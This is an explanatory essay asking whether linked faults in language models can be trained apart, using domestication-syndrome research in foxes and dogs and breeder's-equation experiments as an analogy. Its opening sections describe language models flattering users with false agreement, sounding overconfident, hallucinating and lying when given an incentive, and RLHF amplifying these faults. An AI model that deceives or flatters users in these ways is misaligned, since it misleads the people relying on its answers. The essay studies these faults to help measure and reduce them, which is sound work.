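# Whether linked undesirable behaviors in language models can be trained apart

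## What does it mean for behaviors to be linked, and to be trained apart?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large collection of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Their well-known faults include agreeing with users who are wrong, sounding surer than they should, making things up, and sometimes contradicting their own answers elsewhere. These faults often appear together, so a developer fixing one needs to know how the others will change.

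Animal breeders ran into the same kind of problem first. Tameness, floppy ears and white patches supposedly appear together in domesticated animals (the "domestication syndrome"), and a breeder may want only one of these traits. Geneticists use the term *correlated response* for a change in one trait that comes from selecting on another. The term can also describe a change in one language model behavior that comes from training against another.

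### How a chat model is made

Most chat models go through three stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text by adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network). The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. The second stage, *fine-tuning*, trains it further on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers.

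*Preference training* usually comes last. People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and can then score any answer. The chat model then trains to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In some versions, another AI model picks the preferred answers instead of people.

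Faults can enter at any stage of training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that pretraining will generally produce a model that makes some false statements, even if the training text contains none. In the paper's simplest example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern from which it could infer them.

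### One wrong answer, four possible faults

In an invented exchange, a user tells a model that the lighthouse in her town opened in 1874 and asks it to confirm the date for a plaque. The model replies that the lighthouse certainly opened in 1874, but the real date is 1891. This reply could count as any of four faults, and it takes further questions to find out which.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. One way to check for it is to ask about the lighthouse in a fresh conversation without offering a date. If the model answers 1891, the user's suggestion probably changed the answer. Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only "inappropriate agreement", where the situation called for a correction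 or at least a qualification.

A model is *overconfident* when it states more certainty than its rate of correct answers supports. Researchers can't establish this from one reply, so they have to collect a few hundred answers containing words like "certainly" and count how many are correct. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident.

*Hallucination* is stating something false or made up as if it were fact. The lighthouse reply qualifies on its face, whatever produced it.

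*Deception* is stating something that the model's answers elsewhere show it believes to be false, or otherwise acting to create a false belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for the first kind in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also give the model a prompt with a reason to misstate the same fact, and they count a lie when its statement contradicts that belief. If the model answers 1891 to all three neutral questions, the plaque reply was deceptive as well as sycophantic. If it answers 1868, then 1902, then 1874, it had no settled belief about the date to contradict, so the reply was a hallucination, though the user's suggestion may have influenced which wrong date it gave.

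### Four reasons two behaviors may go together

The same internal parts of the network may produce both behaviors. Biologists call the genetic equivalent *pleiotropy*, where one gene affects several traits. In *The many faces of pleiotropy*, Paaby and Rockman (2013) distinguish a gene that affects two traits independently from a gene that affects one trait, which then affects the other. Both are plausible in a language model. Some part of the network might make replies more accommodating in general, which would increase both agreement with false claims and praise for weak essays. Or the agreement might itself cause the falsehood. A model that agrees with the false date of 1874 has thereby said something false about a lighthouse, so training that stops the agreement also removes that hallucination.

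Two behaviors can become linked because they appear together in the training data. If every agreeable answer in a fine-tuning set also sounds certain, the model can learn both habits, though agreeing with someone doesn't require certainty. This resembles genetic *linkage*, in which two genes, each affecting its own trait, sit close together on a chromosome and are usually inherited together. Recombination, the reshuffling of chromosome pieces between generations, can separate linked genes but can't split a pleiotropic gene, which affects both traits itself. Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, simulated both arrangements and found that the two traits were less tightly associated under linkage than under pleiotropy, even with recombination set to zero. A mutation in one of two linked genes changes only one trait, so the two traits can diverge.

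A developer can imitate recombination by editing the training data, for instance by adding agreeable answers that express doubt and confident answers that disagree. The analogy is loose, because a network trained only on examples that combine the two habits might come to produce both with the same parts, and editing the data afterwards may then be too late to separate them.

**Shared reward.** Two behaviors can depend on separate parts of the model and separate training examples, yet become more common together because the reward is higher for both. The counterpart in biology is joint or *correlational* selection, where particular combinations of traits do better than others. In this case, the fix would be to change the reward.

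Two behaviors may appear linked because their definitions or graders overlap. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of hallucination as one minus the probability of a true answer, and the probability of lying as the same quantity when the model has an incentive to lie. A model that learned more facts could therefore improve on both measures. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed honesty tests actually measure accuracy. Across 27 models, they found that those with more training compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Using an accuracy test to measure honesty would have made honesty seem to improve with compute.

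Grading errors can make separate behaviors look linked. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) had two people grade answers to factual questions, some of which were missing a key detail. The graders agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both marked for correctness, but both had marked many replies that only asked for the missing detail as wrong answers, and the researchers had to correct 247 labels. With the original labels, training a model to ask more questions could have looked like training it to hallucinate. AI graders can also show a halo effect, in which a good score on one quality raises the score for another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in AI systems that score essays, and in human raters too.

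These reasons can all apply at once, and seeing two faults together doesn't reveal which are at work.

### How preference training can favor agreement

Researchers have studied the shared reward in most detail for sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic and used GPT-4 to describe how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' picks from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked.

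The reward model used to train Claude 2, which learned partly from human comparisons, had a similar weakness. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Preference training doesn't account for all of the sycophancy, because some was already present when reinforcement learning began.

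Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes things worse. Consider a prompt that contains a false claim by the user. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the claim and 0 if it corrects it, let $r$ be the answer's reward, and let $\beta$ be how hard training pushes toward high rewards. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rate of agreement therefore changes by

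$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

where both the covariance and the average run over answers from the model before preference training. If agreeing answers tend to carry more weight, agreement rises.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model agrees with the false claim in 20% of its answers, agreeing answers all score one point more than corrections, and $\beta = 1$. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.72, which raises the rate of agreement from 20% to about 40%. If corrections score one point more instead, the rate falls to about 8%. If the model never agreed before training, the rate stays at zero, because multiplying zero has no effect. Optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. In preference training, that bias comes from the raters' choices.

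To see how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's false suggestion, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions containing such a suggestion, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

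The theorem matters for linked faults because it applies to any behavior that can be scored. If confident wording also earns a higher reward, overconfidence will rise in the same training run as sycophancy, even if the two share no internal parts. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found evidence of such a reward by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models favored the higher score whether or not raters had preferred the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading has a similar effect. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so training for the score encourages made-up answers and discourages admissions of doubt.

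Human raters favor agreement less strongly than the 2023 result might suggest, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta. In three sets of human comparisons, they counted how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a site where users vote between models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreeing was the right thing to do. But for false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

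These results are more compatible than they first appear, because a small average bias toward agreement can hide a large bias on some prompts, where optimization will still push toward agreement. Data with many users who are right could also teach a model to agree in general, which would link the behaviors through shared examples. The Meta team raised this possibility but did not train models on the data to test it.

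AI raters may worsen the bias toward sycophancy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) paired ordinary answers with sycophantic rewrites and found that AI evaluators picked the sycophantic one about 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

### A test for separation

A developer has trained two behaviors apart if the training clearly changes the *target*, the behavior it was meant to change, without changing the *bystander*, the behavior it was meant to leave alone. Testing this requires measuring both behaviors before and after training. The same test works for other interventions, such as adding a steering direction (a vector that makes a behavior more or less frequent) to the model's internal activations. An intervention's *selectivity* is how far it changes its target while leaving the other measured behaviors as they were.

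Whether a test can show that a linked behavior hasn't changed depends on the test's size. With 200 questions, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the test could easily miss a small change. Training a second copy of the model without the targeted ingredient, for comparison, also helps because further training of any kind can shift behavior.

The table shows four possible outcomes of training against sycophancy. All its numbers are invented.

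| | Agrees with false claims (target) | Sounds certain when wrong (bystander) | Accepts valid corrections (good behavior) | Praises weak work (another form of the fault) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Target moves alone | 10% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Bystander moves with it | 10% | 12% | 90% | 25% |
| Good behavior is lost | 10% | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Fault returns in another form | 10% | 30% | 90% | 60% |

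A developer who looked only at the first column would report the same success four times.

When training against one fault also reduces another, the developer may welcome the result. It is still evidence that the two behaviors are linked, and the same link can work against the developer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. Training can also weaken a good behavior. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that models trained to be less sycophantic can become worse at changing their answers when the evidence calls for it.

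A fault is hardest to catch when it returns in another form, because nobody may be measuring the new form. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they tried to make a small model less long-winded. They subtracted points from the reward for every extra token in an answer. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as they intended, and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test held steady. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

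They also proved that scoring a fixed collection of existing answers can't reveal this kind of substitution, however good the scoring is. Detecting the new fault requires measuring it in answers the model writes after the change. They found that none of 30 published attempts to remove a bias from preference training reported enough to rule out substitution.

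## Did dog breeding break the domestication syndrome?

In 1868 Charles Darwin described a set of traits that domesticated mammals have and their wild relatives mostly lack. This set, called the domestication syndrome, includes tameness, floppy ears, white patches, shorter muzzles, smaller teeth and smaller brains, though few species show all of them. *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals* (Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch, 2014) lists docility in every domesticated species, floppy ears in eight and curly tails in only three (dogs, foxes and pigs).

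If a single mechanism produces all the traits of the domestication syndrome, breeders should find it hard to get one trait without the others. We can check this in dogs, because people have bred them for very different looks and temperaments over the past two centuries.

### Belyaev's foxes

Much of the case for a single mechanism comes from one experiment, which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Novosibirsk in 1959. He bred foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His team put a hand into each fox's cage, noted how frightened or aggressive the fox was, and let only the tamest breed. They kept an unselected line for comparison and later bred another line for aggression.

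Within about ten generations, some of the tame foxes were seeking out human contact. The team also reported floppy ears, turned-up tails, patchy coats and a longer breeding season, although they had selected for none of these. These traits appeared to be side effects of selecting for tameness. Belyaev suspected that animals under less stress produced different hormone levels, which changed how their genes worked during development.

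### How a shortage of cells could cause many traits

Wilkins and colleagues traced the link further back, to the *neural crest*, a group of stem cells that forms along the back of an early embryo and then migrates through the body. Some of the cells become pigment cells. Others help form the jaws, ears and teeth, or the core of the adrenal glands, which release adrenaline when an animal is frightened.

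The proposed chain of events starts when a breeder picks the calmest animals. These tend to have smaller or less active adrenal glands, in some cases because they inherited gene variants that let fewer neural crest cells reach their destinations. The same variants leave other tissues short of these cells. Skin without pigment cells grows white hair, and the ears and jaws may develop differently too. The white patches often appear on the paws and the tip of the tail, which fits the hypothesis because the cells have to travel farthest to reach them.

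Wilkins and colleagues expected dozens of genes to contribute, each with a small effect. The single cause they propose is therefore a shortage of cells, which many genes can produce. This is still an explanation by pleiotropy, because each variant that reduces the supply of cells should affect several traits. If they are right, tamer animals within a population should also be more likely to have white patches and floppy ears.

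### The Swedish dog records

In *Behavioural correlations of the domestication syndrome are decoupled in modern dog breeds*, Hansen Wheat, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019) tested the behavioral part of the syndrome. They used the Swedish Kennel Club's records of 76,158 pedigree dogs that took a standard behavior test between 1997 and 2013. Seven of the 78 breeds were "ancient", such as the Siberian husky and the Shiba. These breeds are more than 500 years old and still carry detectable wolf ancestry. The other 71 were "modern", mostly products of strict breeding over the past 200 years.

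In the test, a stranger greets and handles the dog, then invites it to play tug-of-war with a rag. In other parts of the test, something startles the dog at close range, two people dressed as ghosts walk slowly toward it, and a person in a cape claps and moves erratically 40 meters away. A trained observer scores each reaction from 1 to 5.

The researchers chose seven of these scores. They classed sociability and playfulness as *prosocial* behaviors, and two measures of fearfulness and three of aggression as *reactive* ones. If the syndrome holds, scores within each group should correlate positively, because sociable dogs should also be playful and fearful dogs should also be aggressive. Correlations between the groups should be negative, because friendlier dogs should be less fearful and less aggressive.

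For each breed, the researchers calculated correlations for 17 pairs of scores, adjusting for sex, age, location and the observer. They then averaged each correlation across breeds, giving more weight to breeds with more dogs and allowing for how closely the breeds were related. A correlation of zero means no association, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The table shows the averages with their 95% intervals.

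| | Ancient breeds | Modern breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Between prosocial and reactive behaviors (expected to be negative) | −0.088 (−0.155 to −0.020) | −0.018 (−0.071 to 0.030) |
| Within each group of behaviors (expected to be positive) | 0.103 (0.015 to 0.187) | 0.087 (0.019 to 0.158) |

In modern breeds, the correlation between prosocial and reactive behaviors was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the difference from ancient breeds was statistically significant. The correlations among prosocial behaviors and among reactive behaviors were almost unchanged. Two pairs of behaviors probably account for most of this stability, because theirs were the only expected positive correlations that differed clearly from zero on their own.

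The correlation shrank in modern breeds because the scores varied together less, not because they were more spread out. The average covariance (how far two scores rise and fall together) went from −0.063 in ancient breeds to −0.010 in modern breeds, while the spread was the same in both.

The pattern also appeared in the breeds' average scores. Among ancient breeds, 15 of the 17 correlations had the predicted sign, but among modern breeds only eight did, about as many as expected by chance.

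### How much did breeding break?

The link was weak even in the ancient breeds, so if modern breeds did lose most of it, the change was small. With a correlation of −0.088, one behavior accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Noise in a single test could explain some of that weakness, but scores on this test match dogs' everyday behavior fairly well (an average reliability of 0.75), so the true link is unlikely to be strong.

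The comparison also included few dogs from ancient breeds, only 251 of the 76,158, or about 36 per breed.

The evidence comes from comparing breeds, not from a selection experiment. Nobody tested the ancestors of modern breeds, so the ancient breeds have to stand in for them. Breeders of the ancient breeds may have favored dogs that were both friendly and calm, which would have created or preserved the correlation. Hansen Wheat and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the seven ancient breeds come from three separate regions and include hunting dogs, sled dogs and companions. The study also had no genetic data, and the correlations it measured between behaviors may differ from those between the underlying genes.

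Recent selection for particular breeds is still a plausible explanation, though the records can't confirm it. If one breeder selects for playful dogs that are wary of strangers and another selects for playful dogs that welcome them, playfulness will stop predicting wariness across the two breeds.

### Ears, tails and white coats

A follow-up study, *Morphology does not covary with predicted behavioral correlations of the domestication syndrome* (Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wheat, 2020), added physical traits. It used official breed descriptions to record whether each of the same 78 breeds had white markings, floppy ears or a curly tail. None of the three traits predicted either of the others. They also didn't predict how strongly a breed's behaviors correlated, and the intervals excluded any effect larger than about 0.04. Breeds with all three traits had no stronger behavioral correlations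 than breeds with none.

These results are weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than they first seem, because kennel clubs write coat color and ear shape into breed standards and breeders have therefore selected for them directly. That selection could have broken an association that existed in early dogs, or there may never have been one. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

Free-ranging dogs are a useful test because nobody breeds them to a standard. *Dogs of War* (2025) studied such dogs in areas affected by war and had complete records of physical traits for 395 of them. Snout shape, ear shape, tail shape and white patches showed no significant correlations with one another across the whole sample. In one of the three zones, ear shape did correlate with the amount of white when the researchers tested that pair by itself. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis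 in Dogs* (2023) found that pigmentation did not predict levels of the stress hormone cortisol, although the neural crest hypothesis would suggest a connection between coat and stress.

The follow-up also weakened the main result of the 2019 study, using a different statistical model that pooled all 17 behavioral correlations. Ancient breeds again had stronger correlations, by 0.060, but the interval ran from −0.004 to 0.129, which just includes zero. Pooling may partly explain this, since it mixes the correlations that had weakened with those that had barely changed. Even so, the evidence that breeding separated these behaviors is suggestive at best.

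### Were the foxes already domesticated?

Dogs may be too far from their origins to settle the matter. The foxes should be better evidence, because Belyaev's team watched the selection happen. But Lord, Larson and colleagues argued in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019) that the experiment started much later in the domestication process than people thought.

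The founding foxes descended from foxes that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had bred since the late 1800s, though Wilkins and colleagues had called the founders "effectively wild". The farmers selected for fur, including white markings. They probably also selected for calmness without meaning to, because most wild foxes would not breed in captivity and the females often ate their young. Photographs and records from these farms show friendly foxes, white patches and occasional floppy ears before Belyaev began his experiment.

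Lord and colleagues also collected the published figures for the experiment itself. White patches appeared in 12% of the tame line and 1% of the unselected line, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Floppy ears, the syndrome's best-known trait, were very rare in both lines, with pups' ears staying floppy longer than usual in 0.23% of the tame line and 0.17% of the unselected line.

They proposed three requirements for a trait to belong to the syndrome. It must appear, or become much more common, when selection for tameness begins; it must be more frequent in the selected population; and within that population, tamer individuals must be more likely to have it. They found no species that met all three, and for the foxes they found no data on the third. Without such data, chance is a serious alternative explanation. In a small closed population, a single white-patched male with many offspring can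 make white patches common, whatever his temperament.

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder defended the syndrome in a 2020 letter, arguing that finding its traits in the founders can't disprove its existence. *The domestication of the larynx* (Lesch and Fitch, 2024) also defended it, pointing out that the tame and unselected lines came from the same founders, so the founders' history can't explain the differences between them.

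This is a good reply to the point about Canada, but it doesn't rule out chance, which can make two small populations diverge even when they start out the same. Chance is less likely because the Novosibirsk group reported similar changes in rats and mink. However, Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, note that traits of the syndrome also appeared in the foxes bred for aggression, which selection for tameness can't explain.

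Part of the dispute is about definitions. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) thought the three requirements were too strict because they build a particular cause into the definition. They defended a small core of shared changes in behavior, body size, brain size and color, but agreed there was little evidence that pleiotropy caused them.

Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020), in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, replied that the only trait all domesticated animals share is tameness, which they share by definition. They also argued that many of the brain comparisons used the wrong wild animal. One study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from domestic horses.

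### One cause or several?

Sánchez-Villagra, Geiger and Schneider (2016) observed in *The taming of the neural crest* that whether the traits change together is a separate question from whether the neural crest is the reason. In *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) accept a limited core syndrome but argue that a correlated response doesn't establish pleiotropy, since linkage can also produce one.

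Crossing animals over several generations can help show whether one gene affects several traits or whether separate, linked genes do. In chickens, the genes for several domestication traits first seemed to sit in the same places. After more generations of crossing, they turned out to be distinct but linked.

Rats are an even more direct test. The lines that Belyaev's group selected for tameness had more white spots, as expected from the syndrome. Other researchers then crossed tame rats with aggressive ones, which reshuffled the genes over two generations, and studied more than 700 animals. If the same gene variants caused both traits, the tamer grandchildren should also have been whiter. They weren't, and the regions of the genome associated with tameness did not overlap with those associated with coat color.

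The main evidence on the other side comes from comparing genes across species. Rubio and Summers (2022), in *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome*, compared 15 domesticated mammals (counting the bonobo, which some researchers think domesticated itself) with 15 wild relatives. They looked for places in each gene where changes to the protein had built up unusually fast, a sign that selection favored them. Ten of 11 neural crest genes had more such places in the domesticated species, but only three of 11 comparison genes did.

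The difference is striking, though one of the wild relatives was again Przewalski's horse. The larger problem, which Johnsson and colleagues had already raised about earlier genome studies, is that neural crest genes do many jobs in the body, so evidence of selection on a gene doesn't reveal which job mattered. It also doesn't show that any one variant changed several traits.

Lesch and Fitch suggest a test that could distinguish between the hypotheses. Neural crest cells form almost all of the thyroid cartilage, the largest part of the voice box. If domestication reduced the supply of these cells, the cartilage should differ in size or shape between tame foxes and unselected ones. They argue that no rival hypothesis predicts such a difference, and they knew of no study that had examined the foxes' voice boxes.

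### Could captivity favor all the traits at once?

Gleeson and Wilson propose that captivity gives domesticated animals similar traits by changing who gets to reproduce, so their explanation needs no shared mechanism inside the animal. Males no longer have to fight for mates, and females have less choice among them. Food becomes reliable and predators disappear, but mothers face the stress of living close to people. These changes are similar for pigs, rats and foxes, so similar traits should follow. On this view, many of the traits involve neural crest cells because those cells help produce much of what animals use to fight, attract mates and bear young, including horns, teeth, bright colors and stress hormones.

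Their best example is an early 20th-century experiment in which researchers brought wild rats into captivity and bred them for 25 generations. Only six of the 20 wild females bred at first, and most neglected or destroyed their litters. Nobody tried to tame the rats or chose calm ones to breed. Yet later generations lost their fear of people and became more fertile than wild rats, and some had patchy coats or short tails.

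The rats show that a breeder can get tame animals without choosing them for tameness. They don't rule out the neural crest hypothesis, though, because life in cages still favored calmer rats. Gleeson and Wilson also allow that some patchy coats may come from the kind of mutation Wilkins and colleagues proposed. Lesch and Fitch reply that changes in reproduction could themselves result from selection for tameness.

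The argument has continued, and *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* (2025), a paper on human evolution, presents both the neural crest account and the objections to it.

Gleeson and Wilson's proposal is the biological version of the shared reward described earlier for language models. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. To get tame animals without white patches, a breeder could cross and reselect them if the genes are merely linked, or change the conditions if captivity favors both traits. If the same variants cause both, the breeder would have to find other variants that affect only one trait.

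The evidence from dogs suggests that behaviors found together early in selection may not stay together once people select for other combinations. Giving a group of traits a name also doesn't show that they have one cause. A developer who sees sycophancy and overconfidence fall together in one round of training has similar reason not to count on that happening in the next. The evidence from dogs doesn't show how hard it is to separate two traits on purpose, because nobody set out to breed dogs that were sociable but fearful and counted the generations it took. Biologists have run experiments of that kind on other animals.

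## What decides whether two linked traits can be selected apart?

Breeders can estimate beforehand how hard it will be to change one trait while keeping another constant, using an equation from genetics that needs only the genetic correlation between the traits and the strength of selection on each. The equation works fairly well, but two pairs of traits with similar measured correlations can respond very differently to selection. How the traits develop in the animal seems to matter as much as how closely they correlate.

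### The breeder's equation

Suppose a breeder wants mice with longer legs that weigh no more than before. Longer-legged mice tend to be heavier, partly because some genes affect both traits. The *multivariate breeder's equation* predicts how the averages of both traits will change in one generation:

$$R = G\beta$$

Here the response $R$ lists the change in each trait's average. The *selection gradient* $\beta$ lists how strongly a mouse's breeding success depends on each trait when the other stays the same. The matrix $G$ describes inherited variation. Its diagonal entries are the genetic variances of each trait, and its other entries are the genetic covariances between traits.

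To keep the numbers simple, let both traits have a genetic variance of 1 and a genetic correlation of 0.6. If the breeder selects on leg length alone, then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Legs lengthen by one unit, and weight rises by 0.6 units although the breeder did not select for it. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* applies the equation to a mustard plant and separates the response into a direct part, caused by selection on the trait itself, and an indirect part, caused by selection on all the traits correlated with it.

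To hold weight still, the breeder has to select against it just hard enough to cancel the indirect part:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Weight now stays the same, but legs lengthen by only 0.64 units per generation, so reaching the same leg length takes about 1.6 times as many generations. For a correlation of $r$, the fraction of progress that remains is $1-r^2$, which reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect. A correlation of 0.3 slows progress by only 9%. At 0.95, legs lengthen by just 0.0975 units per generation, and reaching the same length takes about ten times as many generations.

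Selecting the traits apart is somewhat harder in practice than the equation predicts, because selecting on two traits at once means rejecting more animals, and a breeder needs enough of them left to breed. The equation also covers only one generation. Using it for ten or twenty assumes that $G$ stays the same, even though selection makes some gene variants common and eliminates others.

### Longer legs on mice of the same weight

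Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues carried out almost exactly this breeding program in *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* (2014). They X-rayed mice at eight weeks old to measure the tibia (the shin bone). Within each family, they ranked the mice by tibia length and by tibia length relative to body size, added the two ranks, and bred from the top male and female. They bred two lines this way and a third at random.

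After 14 generations, the selected mice had tibias 9–13% longer than the randomly bred mice, with no significant difference in body mass. The genetic correlation between the traits was 0.40 in one selected line and 0.48 in the other, so about a fifth of the genetic variation in tibia length was tied to body mass, and selection could act on the rest without changing body mass.

The ranking system favored lighter mice as well as longer bones, much as $\beta = (1, -0.6)$ does in the worked example. The researchers estimated that body size (measured as the cube root of mass) would have fallen by 8–11% if the traits had been genetically independent. The correlation increased body size enough to roughly cancel that decrease. Without the correlation, the predicted gain in tibia length would have been 20–30% greater.

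The final tibias were 3–7% shorter than the equation predicted. Much of the shortfall may come from a few generations in which both traits shrank, probably because of conditions in the mouse colony. Still, a moderate correlation slowed the separation without preventing it, roughly as the equation predicts.

Most experiments of this kind, usually on plants or insects, have also separated correlated traits. The best-known exception involves the spots on a butterfly's wings.

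### Two correlations, two outcomes

The tropical butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has a row of eyespots along the edges of its wings. Each has a white center, a black ring and a gold outer ring. Butterflies with one large spot tend to have other large spots, and butterflies with one unusually gold spot tend to have other gold ones.

Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, compared attempts to break each of these associations. In some lines, they selected two spots in the same direction, making both larger or both more gold. In others, they selected the spots in opposite directions, for instance making one more gold and the other more black. They ran two copies of each line for ten generations, usually breeding from the 40 most extreme of about 200 females.

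| | Spot size | Spot color |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic correlation between the two spots (standard error) | 0.58 (0.10) | 0.68 (0.15) |
| Selection in the same direction | Moved 4–6 standard deviations | Moved 2–3 standard deviations |
| Selection in opposite directions | Produced combinations absent from the starting population | Produced no new combinations |
| Average response per unit of selection, opposite directions compared with same direction | About equal | About one-sixth |

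The sizes separated easily, but the colors hardly separated at all. The researchers had expected similar results for both, based on the correlations alone.

They explain the difference by how the butterfly makes a spot. Cells at the center of each future spot release a chemical signal that weakens as it spreads. The surrounding cells turn black where the signal is strong and gold where it is weaker. A stronger signal makes a larger spot, and each spot has its own source, so a mutation can enlarge one without changing its neighbor. The balance of black and gold depends on the signal level at which cells switch color. If that level is the same across the whole wing, a mutation that changes it will recolor every spot.

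A test on developing wings supports this account. The researchers pricked the wings where no spot normally grows, which causes an extra one to form. The extra spots were more gold in lines selected for gold spots and more black in lines selected for black ones. Selection on two spots had therefore changed how tissue elsewhere on the butterfly responded to a signal.

The size and color experiments used different pairs of spots, but this does not seem to explain their different results. Selecting the forewing spots for opposite sizes also separated the sizes of two hindwing spots, by about two standard deviations, and the researchers could not separate the colors of those same two hindwing spots.

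Other explanations remain possible. Natural selection may once have favored butterflies whose spots were all large or all small, creating a correlation between separate genes that selection in opposite directions could quickly undo. The population might also have contained a few useful gene variants for size and, by chance, none for color. Finally, the margin of error for the measured color correlation includes 0.95, a value at which the breeder's equation predicts very slow separation, so the equation may have been right about color.

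Developers face the same practical difficulty under any of these explanations. The two pairs of traits had similar correlations, measured about as well as researchers usually can, and those correlations did not predict which pair selection could separate.

### How one group of butterflies escaped

If all spots on a wing share one switching level, related species should rarely have spots of different color balance on the same wing. *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots* (Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues, 2020) tested this in 1,249 male butterflies from 288 species and subspecies. In nearly every genus, the two main forewing spots had closely matching proportions of yellow. The exception was *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar in which many species have a broad yellow ring around the rear spot and a narrow one around the front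 spot.

The researchers then moved the signaling cells of the rear spot farther forward in 473 *Heteropsis* pupae. The moved cells made narrow yellow rings at the front of the wing, though they should have made broad ones everywhere if their signal were unusual. Where a new spot extended backward across a particular vein, its ring abruptly widened. The signal was the same, but the tissue behind the vein responded to it differently.

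Evolution had therefore added a condition that limited the extra yellow to the area behind this vein. After that, color patterns diversified quickly across most of the genus, though one early branch still shows the old limit. Ten generations of selection can show what the variation in one population allows, but not that two traits will always stay together.

Plant breeders have reduced the side effects of a pleiotropic gene in a similar way. *Constraints Evolve* (Pavličev and Cheverud, 2015) describes a mutation that doubled the amount of lysine, a nutrient, in corn kernels but also made them soft, bitter and vulnerable to insects. Breeders kept the mutation and found variants of other genes that suppressed the softness while preserving the extra lysine. These variants largely removed the mutation's side effects.

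### When one trait is built from another

When one trait depends on another but not the reverse, it can be much easier to remove the dependent trait alone than to remove the other alone. The breeder's equation doesn't capture this asymmetry because it describes the link by covariance, and the covariance of leg length with weight is the same as that of weight with leg length.

In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) studied this with small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate at random and compete for processor time. A program earns extra time by performing logical operations on numbers. One operation, EQU, checks whether two bits match. Two simpler ones are OR, which checks whether at least one bit is a 1, and AND, which checks whether both are.

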